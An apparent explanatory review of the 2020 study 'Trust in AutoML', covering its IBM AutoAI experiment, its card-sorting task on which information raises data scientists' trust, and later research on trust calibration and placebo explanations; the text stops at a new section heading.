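# Trust in AutoML: the 2020 study by Drozdal, Weisz, Wang, Muller and colleagues of what data scientists need to know before trusting automated machine learning

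## What AutoML does and what the study asked

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that takes over most of the work of building a predictive model. A person supplies a table of data and names the column to predict. The software then prepares the data, builds new input columns, chooses a learning algorithm and tunes it. By 2019 Google, Microsoft and IBM offered such tools, as did smaller firms like H2O and DataRobot, and some required no programming. Users of these tools have to decide whether to rely on a model they did not build.

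*Trust in AutoML*, by Jaimie Drozdal, Gaurav Dass and colleagues, is a study of what data scientists want to know before they trust automated machine learning. It was presented at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference (IUI) in March 2020. Drozdal, Dass, Bingsheng Yao and Changruo Zhao worked at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Justin Weisz, Dakuo Wang and Michael Muller worked at IBM Research, Lin Ju worked at IBM, and Hui Su had a post at both Rensselaer and IBM. The paper draws on earlier work by Muller, who is seventh of the nine authors. Five of the nine were affiliated with IBM, which sells AutoAI, the tool the experiment centred on.

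### One run, step by step

IBM's tutorial *Automate model building with AutoAI* uses a table of past loan applicants, with one row per person and a column that records whether each turned out to be a good or bad risk. The user uploads the file, picks "Risk" as the column to predict, unticks the customer number so that the model will not learn from it, and presses a button. The user can change other settings first, but the tutorial uses the defaults.

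The software starts by cleaning the table. According to IBM's *AutoAI implementation details*, it sorts the columns into numbers and categories and drops any column with the same value in every row. By default, it then replaces a missing number, such as an applicant's income, with the column's average, and a missing category with the most common one.

The software next chooses an algorithm from about a dozen candidates, including logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, turned into a probability) and the random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are combined). Training all of them on all the data would be slow. IBM's *AutoAI overview* describes a faster method, in which the software tries the candidates on a small part of the table, keeps the most accurate, and repeats this with larger parts until it has selected one.

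AutoAI builds four pipelines from the winning algorithm. A pipeline is the sequence of steps from raw table to working model, and Drozdal and colleagues use the word interchangeably with "model".

- Pipeline 1 is the algorithm with its default settings.
- Pipeline 2 has tuned hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts, such as how deep a decision tree may grow.
- Pipeline 3 has engineered features, which are new columns made out of old ones.
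- Pipeline 4 has both.

In feature engineering, the software computes new columns from existing ones. For example, a loan applicant may owe money to several lenders, and the total can predict default better than any single debt, so the software adds a column for it. It also tries products, ratios, logarithms and many other transformations, and keeps the sequences that raise accuracy. Tuning is also a search. Testing each setting requires training and scoring another model, so the software builds an approximation, quick to compute, of how settings relate to performance and uses it to decide what to test next.

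At the end, the user gets a leaderboard that ranks the pipelines by accuracy unless the user asks for another measure. In the tutorial, Pipeline 3 came first. The user can open it, see its scores and which columns mattered most, and deploy it.

The ranking leaves out much of what the software did. After the cleaning step, an income that the software filled in looks the same as one the applicant reported. The losing algorithms may not appear anywhere. A new column may come with its formula, but the formula doesn't explain why the software chose that column over the alternatives. IBM cautions that its list of typical uses for each transformation does not explain how the software picks transformations. Similarly, a tuned setting appears without the values it beat.

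Tools differ in how much of this they disclose, and AutoAI now lets users save the code of a run. But at the time of the study, Weidele, Weisz and colleagues (2019) complained in *AutoAIViz*, a related paper at the same conference, that such systems often gave users little or no information about how they arrived at their models. Wang and Muller also co-wrote that paper.

### Why data scientists might mind

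Two studies that Muller coauthored in 2019 help explain why many data scientists care about all this even when they get an accurate model in minutes.

The first, which Muller led, drew on interviews with 21 data science professionals about how they handle their data. It described five degrees of human involvement, in which people discover, capture, curate, design, and sometimes create data. Drozdal and colleagues take from it the idea that data science is closer to a craft than to engineering, since practitioners shape their data much as artists shape their material. *Configurations of Data Science Teams*, a later retrospective on this line of research, makes the related point that people who revise how they collect data also revise what counts as data in their project. If that is right, AutoML removes some tedious work, but also the hands-on work through which people get to know their data.

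In the second study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science*, Wang, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2019) asked data scientists directly about automation. They interviewed 20, all at IBM and more than half working in healthcare. Each interview lasted 35 to 60 minutes and included a demonstration of an AutoML tool. Of the 20, 11 had heard of the technology and only 5 had tried it, so most of their opinions were about a tool they had just seen for the first time.

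The interviewees had mixed opinions of AutoML. "I hate it, but it is the future," one said. Another had given a tool a problem his team had already solved. The tool's model beat theirs, and they rebuilt their own as it recommended. He had not used the tool since, and wondered whether using it felt like cheating, or like putting himself out of a job. A third worried about how anyone would capture what people learn while building a model by hand once the process was automatic.

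The interviewees disagreed about what would make them trust an AutoML tool. One wanted to see how the tool had built the model and with what parameters. Another said that only the accuracy of the results would count. A third did not want to see the tool's code and would trust the tool if it had been tested. A fourth would not trust a tool that took in data and returned an answer without explaining how it had cleaned the data. Wang and colleagues added that, as far as they knew, nobody had studied how data scientists come to trust AutoML models enough to use them in practice. *Trust in AutoML*, which shares three authors with that earlier paper, took up this question.

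### Trust, transparency and understandability

Drozdal and colleagues define three terms before they test anything.

Drozdal and colleagues define *trust* as the extent to which a person is confident in a system's recommendations and decisions, and willing to act on them. They take this definition from work in 2000 by Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor on trust between people and computers. The experiment measures confidence by asking participants to rate their trust on a scale, and willingness to act by asking whether they would put any of the models to real use.

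*Transparency* is how well an interface lets an operator understand what an automated agent intends, how well it performs, what it will do next and how it reasons. This definition comes from research on people who supervise several unmanned vehicles at once. *Understandability* is how comprehensible the tool is.

The authors immediately caution that high transparency does not necessarily lead to high understandability. This fits a little awkwardly with the definition they have just borrowed, under which an interface that doesn't help anyone comprehend the system would not count as transparent. In practice they use the word more loosely. In the experiment, making a tool more transparent means displaying something it used to hide, and whether people then understand the tool better has to be measured separately. The caution makes sense on this looser reading, because a tool can display a diagram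 that confuses its readers.

They distinguish three kinds of transparency:

- Data transparency shows what the data look like, for example how the values in each column are spread.
- Process transparency shows how the system worked, for example how it engineered features or tuned hyperparameters.
- Model transparency shows how the resulting models perform, for example their accuracy on data held back from training.

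The hypothesis is that information about how an AutoML system works, and about the models it produces, should increase trust in the system, and that a lack of such information should reduce it. This is a prediction about how much data scientists trust the system, not about whether a given model deserves that trust.

An earlier study gave some reason to doubt that trust would follow so easily. Weidele and colleagues had built an interactive chart that draws each pipeline as a line through its steps, algorithm and scores, and lets the user click on a step to see its settings. Ten professional data scientists used it to answer 17 questions about a run. Their average rating of how well they understood AutoML rose from 2.4 to 3.6 out of 5, a statistically significant change. Their trust rose from 2.7 to 3.3, but with ten people a rise of that size could easily be chance (p of about .11). The researchers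 suspected, reasonably, that a larger sample would have settled the question and that 15 minutes with somebody else's data was too short to build trust. The result fits the hypothesis but gives it little support, and it suggests that understanding may come more readily than trust.

The second caution in *Trust in AutoML* concerns quantity. A designer can always make a tool more transparent by adding information, but at some point users can no longer take it in. Even if the hypothesis holds, then, a designer still has to know what to show first. The two research questions follow from this:

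1. To what extent do new transparency features affect people's trust in an AutoML system and their understanding of it?
2. Which information is highly important for establishing trust in such a system, and which is not?

The researchers addressed the first question with an experiment on 20 students and the second with a card-ranking task for the same students. First, they had to find out what existing tools showed and what users found missing.

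### The think-aloud pilot

Drozdal and colleagues recruited four computer science graduate students, without pay, to use four commercial products: Google's AutoML Tables, Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning Studio, H2O's Driverless AI, and AutoAI, the IBM tool described above. They picked these products because they were popular, required no code, and covered every step from preparing data to evaluating models. Each student used all four in random order, spending 30 minutes on each.

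The students' task was to generate and evaluate models for the Titanic dataset, a passenger list that beginners in machine learning often use to practise predicting who survived. The students thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers asked them whether the tool was showing everything they needed at that moment and how a particular chart or piece of information was affecting their trust. At the end each student named a favourite.

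They named four different ones, and their complaints differed too. Two students cared most about the data and kept remarking on how little the tools let them explore it, before or after cleaning. Another cared most about model selection and objected that the tools did not show which candidate models they had evaluated.

All four students were confused about the process. "I have no idea what was done to the data," said one. A second would not use the software because it was unclear what was happening while it ran. A third called feature engineering complicated and important, "but I don't know how it's doing it." The students had training in computer science and spent half an hour with each tool, working on a small table. Their training makes their confusion more informative than it would be in novices, though four students is a small sample.

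Drozdal and colleagues based the experiment's two displays on these sessions. One is a set of charts showing how the values in each column of the input data are distributed, which responds to the two students who wanted to see more of the data. The other is a diagram of feature engineering that shows how successive transformations of the table change the model's accuracy. The researchers justify the choice by citing an "overwhelming amount of feedback" that both things were important and missing. That is strong language for a pilot of this size, and they don't say how many comments support it. The displays seem like sensible candidates, but they may not be the two things AutoML users most lacked. The complaint about candidate models was just as clear, and it did not get a display.

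The researchers made 27 cards for the ranking task, using the students' comments and an inventory from the sessions of what the four products showed. Each card pairs a verb with a piece of information, such as "view pre-processed data" or "know how features are engineered". One card covers which types of models the tool considered. Both of the new displays also have a matching card, so the 20 people who saw a display in the experiment would also rank that kind of information against the other information a tool might show them.

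## The experiment: whether showing more raised trust

Drozdal and colleagues tested the two displays on 20 students with some machine learning experience, after excluding a 21st recruit who turned out to know too little. Fifteen were graduate students and five were undergraduates. Seven studied information technology, four studied computer science, and the rest studied business analytics, mathematics, quantitative finance and other fields. Each spent about an hour on the experiment and the card-ranking task together, for a $10 gift card.

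The students looked at packets of screenshots instead of using AutoAI itself, because a live run would have taken too long. The screenshots did not show IBM's name or logo. They came from a single run that the researchers had done in advance, which produced four pipelines. The researchers presented these as models for deciding whether to approve a loan. The students could also consult the tool's online documentation and a list of what each column in the data meant.

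### What the students saw and answered

Every student reviewed a base packet and one of two extended packets. The order was random, and half the students started with the base packet.

- The base packet (V1) had the raw data table, a picture of how the tool created the pipelines, and a lot about how they performed: accuracy and similar scores, two curves that show how different kinds of error trade off, and a count of right and wrong predictions. It also had a chart of the most important columns and a table of the transformations behind any engineered features.
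- The data packet (V2A) had all of this plus charts of how the values in each column were spread.
- The process packet (V2B) had everything in the base packet plus a diagram of feature engineering.

Each chart in the data packet came with a written explanation, as a substitute for the subject expert a data scientist would normally consult, so the packet also offered some expert guidance. The diagram in the process packet showed versions of the table as points and transformations as lines between them. It highlighted in blue a sequence that had led to a more accurate model, so it also showed the tool succeeding.

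After each packet, a researcher asked whether the student trusted any of the four models enough to use it in a real deployment. The student then rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four measured trust, stating that the tool was a competent performer and that the student trusted it, had confidence in its advice and could depend on it. Nine more, written for the study, measured understanding, such as "I understand the data" and "I understand how new features are generated by the tool". Answers within each set were consistent (Cronbach's alpha was .89 for trust and .80 for understandability, where .70 is the usual minimum).

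The understandability scale measures how much students felt they understood, and nobody quizzed them to check. A student who has just looked at charts of the data may well agree more strongly with "I understand the data", even if the charts taught them nothing.

### The results

| | Base packet (20 students) | Extended packets (same 20) | Data packet (10) | Process packet (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
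| Trust, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Understandability, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Would deploy a model | 3 | 16 | 7 | 9 |

Trust was 0.9 points higher with an extended packet than with the base packet, a difference of more than one standard deviation. Understandability was 0.4 points higher. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance (F = 19.5 for trust and 21.9 for understandability, both p < .001).

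The answers about deployment differed even more, although the four models were the same in both cases. With the base packet, 17 of the 20 students would not deploy any of the models. With an extended packet, 16 would deploy one, including at least 13 who said no with the base packet.

Drozdal and colleagues had expected students to say yes only if they understood and trusted the models, because loan decisions matter so much to the people they affect. But one extra display was enough to change most students' answers. Students may have said yes more readily than the researchers assumed because no actual loans depended on it.

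Trust also rose more than understandability, which is curious. In the earlier test of AutoAIViz, understanding clearly improved, but the gain in trust could have been due to chance. The two studies used different scales, and here understandability started higher, so it had less room to rise. Still, if the displays raised trust by helping people understand the tool, one might expect a larger rise in understandability. Willingness to deploy also correlated more strongly with trust (.67) than with understandability (.38).

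Drozdal and colleagues report a partial eta squared of .36 for trust. This measure of effect size is the share of the variation that the packets account for, after setting aside the variation that other factors explain. The reported value looks odd because the usual conversion from F gives 19.5 / (19.5 + 19), or about .51. However, Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that the conversion does not hold for designs with covariates. The researchers adjusted for several, including gender and previous use of AutoML, which may explain the gap. The conclusion is the same either way, since both values are far above .14, the conventional threshold for a large effect.

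### Which display raised trust

The experiment does not show which display worked better. Drozdal and colleagues write that trust was "higher" with the data packet than with the process packet, but they report averages of 3.9 for the data packet and 4.2 for the process packet, so either the word or the numbers must be wrong. The difference was not statistically significant. Nor was the difference in how many students would deploy a model, which was 7 out of 10 in one group and 9 out of 10 in the other.

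With ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Individual trust ratings typically differed from their group's average by about 0.6 points, and with so few ratings, the two averages would also have had to differ by about 0.6 points to reach significance. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.8 points, nearly as large as the whole gain over the base packet. The deployment question was even less sensitive. Nine people said yes with the process packet, so the difference would have been significant only if three or fewer had said yes with the data packet.

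A more sensitive comparison would have used each student's gain over their own rating of the base packet. The researchers don't report base ratings for the two groups separately, and their significant results come from treating both extended packets as one. Their conclusion that either display raises trust is therefore a little stronger than their evidence, though it is probably right. Only 3 students in the whole study would have deployed a model from the base packet. So at least 4 of the 7 who would have deployed one from the data packet, and at least 6 of the 9 who would have from the process packet, would not have done so from the base packet.

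### Would any extra page have worked?

The students may have guessed what the experiment was for. Someone who reads one packet and then a nearly identical one with a new chart can see what the researchers changed, and may suppose that they hope for a better rating. Randomising the order ensures that both kinds of packet benefit equally if students warm to the tool over the hour, but it doesn't stop them from guessing the purpose. The researchers could have avoided the problem by comparing only the first packet each student saw, ten base packets against ten extended ones, but they don't report that comparison.

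The experiment also had no packet with an uninformative addition, so it cannot separate the effect of what the displays showed from the effect of being shown something extra. Even empty explanations can sway people. In a social psychology experiment, a researcher asked to push in at a library copying machine. When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

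Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea on software. They gave a mock-up of a meal recommendation app to three groups of ten people. One group got no explanations. Another got real ones, such as that the app used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs. The third got placebo explanations, such as that the app needed these details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten with placebos and all ten with real explanations.

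The placebos seem to have affected choices too. The participants were planning meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies include a placebo condition, because without one researchers cannot attribute an effect to the content of an explanation. *Trust in AutoML*, published the following year, did not include one. A placebo packet might have had an extra chart that repeated information already in the packet.

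The meal study is weak evidence about loan models, though. Its groups were as small as those of Drozdal and colleagues, the researchers ran no significance tests, and little depends on a lunch recommendation. Other experiments show that extra information doesn't always raise trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won. People tended to follow their own intuitions, and those who saw the explanations were less inclined to follow the AI. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. The researchers suspected that the explanations were too long or too complex.

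So longer packets were not certain to get higher ratings, and the content of the displays may well have helped. But there is no way to tell how much of the 0.9 points came from that content, and it is unclear how closely the students read the displays. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an online study of decision support, many participants spent little time on the explanations, which surprised the researchers.

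### Did the models deserve more trust?

Higher trust is an improvement only if the system merits it. Users need calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability. Drozdal and colleagues took their trust items from a scale discussed in Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), *Metrics for Explainable AI*, a guide to evaluating systems that explain themselves. Hoffman and colleagues argue that such a system should help people know when to trust or mistrust it. They also recommend measuring trust repeatedly as people gain experience, because it changes.

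The packets gave students summary scores but no experience of this kind, because the students never made loan decisions with a model's help and then found out whether it had been right. The researchers also didn't judge whether any of the four models was fit to deploy. At least 13 students gave opposite answers about the same models, so each student was wrong once. Either the base packet made them too cautious because a model was good enough, or the extended packet made them too confident because none was.

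The choice of dataset gives some reason to worry about overconfidence. Drozdal and colleagues call their dataset Census-Income and describe a model that uses over 35 factors to approve loans. The closest match is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), which has 41 columns from US population surveys and is normally used to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000. The repository's similarly named *Census Income* (1996) has the same target but only 14 columns. Neither contains loan records, and the researchers don't explain how they got from income to loan approval. If they used the standard target, their models predicted income, not whether someone would repay a loan. A careful reviewer could have refused to deploy them for that reason alone. The mismatch applied to every packet, so it doesn't explain the rise in trust, but it makes 16 yeses out of 20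 less reassuring.

A better test would vary the quality of the models. If the data charts help people judge a model, they should lower trust when the data have a serious fault. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether a popular method of explaining single predictions calibrated trust in this way. They found no perceivable effect, and argued that an explanation can calibrate trust only if it reflects how well the model performs or how uncertain it is.

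Tang and Bosch (2025), in *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance*, show that people can trust a model more without using better judgement. They asked 179 US college students to predict whether other students would pass a course. Participants saw five features of a student, made a guess, then saw a model's prediction and chose whether to follow it. One group saw features designed by experts, such as how many test scores were above the class average. The other groups saw features generated by two AutoML tools. Featuretools produced fairly recognisable ones, such as a running count of assignments, while TSFRESH produced obscure ones, such as a correlation computed from average mouse clicks. All the models were between 70% and 75% accurate.

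| Features designed by | Initial trust, out of 5 | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 | 90% | 80% |
| Featuretools | 3.1 | 80% | 78% |
| TSFRESH | 2.7 | 62% | 60% |

These percentages are reconstructed from average counts that Tang and Bosch describe as out of 36 rounds, although each group's counts add up to 12. The counts make sense if each group's cover 12 predictions, of which the model got 9 right and 3 wrong. The trust figures follow the paper's regression results because the description of its chart appears to swap the two tools.

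On this reading, people who trusted the model more accepted more of its predictions, both right and wrong. Only the expert features helped them tell the two apart, and only slightly. The expert group still did best overall, mainly because the model was right three times out of four, so following it usually gave the right answer. With a bad model, the same trust would have hurt their results. Tang and Bosch varied the features and not the displays, so their findings apply to *Trust in AutoML* only indirectly, but they show why a rise in trust is not enough reason to recommend a design.

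*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is safer to tell people about a system's weaknesses. In the study, 418 adults in the UK each judged 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous. Each prediction came with a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the model. Beforehand, participants read one of five introductions. The shortest had no example predictions. Three others added examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fifth gave both kinds and warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the result.

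Warning people about the model's limitations raised their trust without reliably making it more accurate. Their trust in the predictions averaged 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for people who read the shortest introduction. The warning also affected how closely trust matched the model's actual performance, but only on some measures of performance. The set of 15 cases a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well trust in the predictions was calibrated, while the introductions added about 3%. This is partly because the model's accuracy differed between sets, so the same level of trust would match it more closely in some sets than in others. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

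### What the researchers could reply

Drozdal and colleagues could fairly answer that they set out to study how trust begins. A data scientist who refuses to try a tool will never learn whether it deserves trust, and one student in the pilot had refused because the process was unclear. The researchers acknowledge that people may need different information to keep trusting a tool than to start trusting it. They also distinguished trust in a tool from trust in its models. One participant said that a model might be too inaccurate to deploy without making the tool less trustworthy.

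The researchers also acknowledge that they relied on students. Companies build most AutoML tools for professionals, and the researchers planned to repeat the work with other groups. They describe the participants as first-time users of AutoML, but their own analysis compares students who had used it before with those who had not. The experienced students trusted the tool somewhat more in both kinds of packet, though this could be chance (p = .09). Professionals might have valued the data charts more, having seen bad data ruin a model, or they might have wanted much more than one extra display before letting software decide who gets a loan.

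## Which information people ranked as most important

The experiment could not show which kind of information matters more, but Drozdal and colleagues also asked the students directly. Right after rating the packets, the same 20 students ranked 27 cards, drawn up from the pilot, from "most important for trust" to "least important for trust". They thought aloud as they ranked and had blank cards for anything they felt was missing. The researchers published the cards in order of their average rank.

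| Position | Card | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation metrics | Model |
| 2 | Charts of model performance | Model |
| 3 | How the tool pre-processed the raw data | Process |
| 4 | What each column in the raw data means | Data |
| 5 | Chart of each column's distribution | Data |
| 6 | Charts of the raw data's overall distributions | Data |
| 7 | How the tool creates a pipeline | Process |
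| … | | |
| 23 | The new engineered features | Model |
| 24 | How the tool split the data for training and testing | Data |
| 25 | How the tool engineered features | Process |
| 26 | The model's hyperparameters | Model |
| 27 | How the tool optimised hyperparameters | Process |

The students unsurprisingly ranked the card on model performance first, but surprisingly put the card on how the tool split the data 24th. An accuracy score means little unless the software calculated it on rows that were not used to train the model, so whether the score is believable depends on the split. Perhaps the students assumed that a commercial tool would split the data correctly.

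### What the averages hide

Of the three kinds of transparency, data ranked highest on average, although model cards took the top two places. In the published order, where 1 is the most important, the 13 data cards have an average position of 12.4, the nine model cards 15.0 and the five process cards 16.4. The paper doesn't report these averages, which are calculated here from its ranking.

These averages are a poor guide to what to show on screen. Without the two performance cards at the top, the other seven model cards have an average rank of about 19, which is worse than the process cards' average. The process average is based on only five cards, ranked from 3rd to 27th.

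Grouping the cards by stage of the work is a little more informative. The four cards on model evaluation have an average rank of about 11, as do the nine on raw data, while the four on feature engineering average 19 and the two on hyperparameters 26.5. But the evaluation cards varied widely, ranking 1st, 2nd, 18th and 22nd. The students wanted to see how well the models performed, and cared much less about comparing pipelines or models, although AutoML offers several to choose from.

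The cards about raw data also varied in rank. Charts and statistics showing how values were distributed ranked 5th, 6th and 8th, and outliers and missing values were also in the top ten, but the table of raw data ranked 19th. Students apparently wanted help understanding what was in the data more than access to the rows.

Drozdal and colleagues were surprised by the lack of interest in feature engineering, since this step transforms the raw data. The card on the effect of engineered features ranked 12th and the card on how the tool engineered them ranked 25th, so students cared more about what this step achieved than about how it worked.

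The students also disagreed with each other. Six said that information about the raw data mattered most to them, three put processed data above raw data, and two didn't want to see raw data in the tool at all. A single ordering doesn't show this disagreement, and the paper doesn't publish the average ranks behind it, so the 3rd card may have been far ahead of the 10th or only barely. Even if all 20 students had shuffled their cards at random, the cards' average ranks would have differed by chance, mostly falling somewhere between 10.5 and 17.5, and the researchers could still have printed a list from most to least important. The students obviously didn't sort at random, and the top and bottom of the list probably reflect real preferences, but the order in the middle may be due to chance.

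### Why the top-ranked metrics were not enough

The students ranked evaluation metrics and performance charts highest, though the base packet already included both. The packet also had a picture of pipeline creation, and the students had a separate list of column meanings. Although this gave them the information described on four of the top seven cards, 17 of the 20 would not deploy any model.

Most students said yes when an extended packet showed them the same scores, so bad scores can't explain this. People probably want metrics but don't find them sufficient. Someone can refuse to consider a model without knowing its accuracy and still want to know more before letting it approve loans. A ranking can't show this, because it records how much each item matters, not which items people need together.

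Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2023), in *XAutoML*, draw the same conclusion from four earlier studies, in which participants would not use an AutoML model just because it performed well. This support is only partly independent, because one of the four is *Trust in AutoML* itself and Dakuo Wang, one of its coauthors, led two of the others.

If the ranking is right, the most valuable addition to the base packet would have been an explanation of how the tool pre-processed the data, which ranked 3rd, but neither extended packet had a display devoted to it. The data charts correspond to the cards ranked 5th and 6th, and the researchers match the feature engineering diagram to the card ranked 25th.

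### Why a low-ranked display raised trust

The feature engineering diagram is harder to judge, because students who saw it trusted the tool about as much as those who saw the data charts. Drozdal and colleagues cite the card sort as evidence of a clear preference for the charts. But the card sort measured what people think matters to their trust, while the experiment measured what changed their ratings, so the card sort can't settle which of the two increases trust more.

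The small number of participants explains part of the conflict, since the charts may have been slightly better without the experiment detecting it. But chance is unlikely to explain why the diagram seemed to help at all, because so many of the students who saw it became willing to deploy a model.

People may not know which information influences them most. The best evidence for this comes from outside data science. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products, such as a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product from its description, again after reading either customer reviews or an AI summary of reviews, and once more after reading the other. They also ranked the sources by how helpful each had been. In about two-thirds of cases, they gave the higher rank to the source that had changed their ratings more. In about 28%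 of cases, they ranked the reviews higher although the AI summary had influenced them more, and they made the opposite error in only about 5%.

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports a starker mismatch, in which people named urgency as the main factor in whether they wanted AI help with an email, but urgency did not predict their choices at all. One suggested reason is that people give answers that make them look professional. Students taught that good data scientists check metrics and explore data might well rank those cards highly for the same reason.

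I would not push this too far, since two-thirds is better than guessing, and people in the Amazon study tended to rank sources higher when those sources had influenced them more. Drozdal and colleagues could have similarly checked whether students who ranked a display's card highly gained more trust from that display. They don't report doing so, and 20 students would probably have been too few to test it.

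Another possibility is that almost any extra display raises trust, as the placebo explanations tested by Eiband and colleagues seemed to do. Later studies give this idea mixed support:

- Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, had 213 people adjust a simulated egg cooker, starting from settings that an AI recommended. Trust rose when the AI explained which settings to change, and it made no significant difference whether the explanation was a bar chart, a list of rules or a sentence. However, all three carried the same useful information, and people cooked far more perfect eggs with it (54% against 29%). Everyone also did the unexplained eggs first, so practice may have contributed.
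- Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, gave 189 people practice at choosing the best age to claim US Social Security. People found empty explanations as satisfying as informative ones, although those who got informative ones made smaller errors in a later test.
- The same researchers found no such difference in satisfaction in a chess study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), but there neither kind of explanation was significantly more satisfying than none.
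- In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised the trust people reported, and they lowered it for the best of the three classifiers tested.

So an added display can raise trust for reasons unrelated to its content, but it doesn't do so reliably.

Another, more mundane explanation is that the diagram and the card don't match very well. The card was worded "know how features were engineered", but the diagram also showed the gains in accuracy. It therefore displayed the effect of engineered features, which ranked 12th, and model performance, which ranked 2nd. Students could have been indifferent to the method and still liked seeing that it improved accuracy.

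Even a perfect match would not make the results contradictory, because an item ranked 25th of 27 can still have value. The students already had the metrics, so the diagram only had to add something to them. The card sort didn't measure that added value, which is what matters to a designer.

### What the ranking leaves out

The deck limits the result. It had no card for why a model made a particular prediction, and none for which columns influence a model most, although the base packet had a chart of this. Four students used the blank cards to add information they wanted. Drozdal and colleagues promise details of these additions, which would show what the researchers had overlooked, but never give them.

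The students had also just spent time with the packets, and the display they saw could have affected how they ranked the matching cards. The paper doesn't give separate rankings for the two groups.

The ranking reflects what mattered to students in starting to trust a tool that makes models for loan decisions. While sorting the cards, some said their order might change as they kept using the tool. Two said hyperparameters would matter more if they were doing research. Drozdal and colleagues warn against concluding from the bottom two cards that hyperparameter information is unimportant.

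### A second card sort with a wider group

Zöller and colleagues ran a similar exercise before designing their own tool for inspecting AutoML results. They interviewed 16 data scientists, 11 domain experts (people who know a field such as healthcare but often little about machine learning) and nine AutoML researchers. Just over half of the 36 participants worked in industry. In online interviews of about 20 minutes, a researcher explained screenshots of a commercial AutoML tool to each participant, who then ranked 24 cards by importance for trust. Each card had a description and an example picture, which must have helped participants who had never heard of AutoML.

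Performance metrics again came first, with an average rank of 4.5, and performance charts came second, with 8.6. Zöller and colleagues describe explanations of a model's behaviour as the next most important kind of information. These explanations use a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one, either across all the data or around a single prediction. The two surrogate cards averaged 10.7 and 11.3, and a card for comparing the performance and explanations of several models averaged 10.0. The students' deck in 2020 had no equivalent of the surrogate cards.

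Unlike the 2020 paper, *XAutoML* publishes the average ranks. Sixteen of the 24 cards averaged between 11.9 and 14.9, which justifies some caution about the middle of any such list. The averages are close partly because people in different roles wanted different information. Ranks differed significantly by role for eight cards, including all those in this table except performance metrics.

| Average rank (1 = most important, 24 = least) | Domain experts | Data scientists | AutoML researchers |
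|---|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Meaning of the columns | 7.9 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Statistics of the input data | 10.3 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| The complete pipeline | 16.2 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| How the tool chooses pipelines | 17.5 | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| How the tool chooses hyperparameters | 17.8 | 14.7 | 7.7 |

The AutoML researchers ranked the complete pipeline and how the tool chooses pipelines slightly above performance metrics, though with nine people the difference could be chance. They ranked the choice of hyperparameters fourth. This fits what the two students had said about research in 2020. Domain experts, by contrast, said they lacked the background to use algorithm names.

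The biggest disagreement with the 2020 ranking is about the input data. The students put column meanings and distributions near the top, while Zöller's data scientists put all four cards about the input data among their five least important, saying they would always explore the data themselves before running AutoML. The students had only paper packets and couldn't explore the data, so their interest in data charts may reflect their situation more than what data scientists want from AutoML. The card on how the tool pre-processed the data also ranked lower, at 15th of 24 overall compared with 3rd in 2020.

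Seven of the 36 people added cards of their own. One wanted to compare the AutoML model with an existing analytical model, and another wanted to compare the data at different stages of a pipeline to check that nothing relevant had been lost. The other five wanted to change a pipeline or its hyperparameters and see how its performance changed. The students' deck had included a card for editing a pipeline, which ranked 17th.

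## The design recommendations and what later studies found

Drozdal and colleagues end with advice for designers of AutoML tools, much of it posed as questions for other researchers. Some of their five main suggestions have much more evidence behind them than others.

- Tools should show the data both before and after transformation, perhaps with small charts inside the diagram of the pipeline. The experiment gives some support to charts of the raw data. It didn't test charts of transformed data, and students ranked the card for visualising pre-processed data 13th of 27.
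- Tools may need to let users personalise what they see. The students clearly disagreed about which data they wanted, but that doesn't show that adjustable displays would help them.
- The information should fit the purpose. Participants in all three parts of the study distinguished between using AutoML for research and using it in everyday work, though the only specific example is the two students' remarks about hyperparameters.
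- Researchers should look further into the difference between trusting a tool and trusting one of its models. The paper cites one participant's comment on this.
- Researchers should study displays that help people detect and reduce bias. This idea comes from other literature, which warns that loan models can inherit discrimination against women and people of colour. The students saw no such display.

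Later researchers tested several of these ideas, often while studying something else.

### Better models, less confidence

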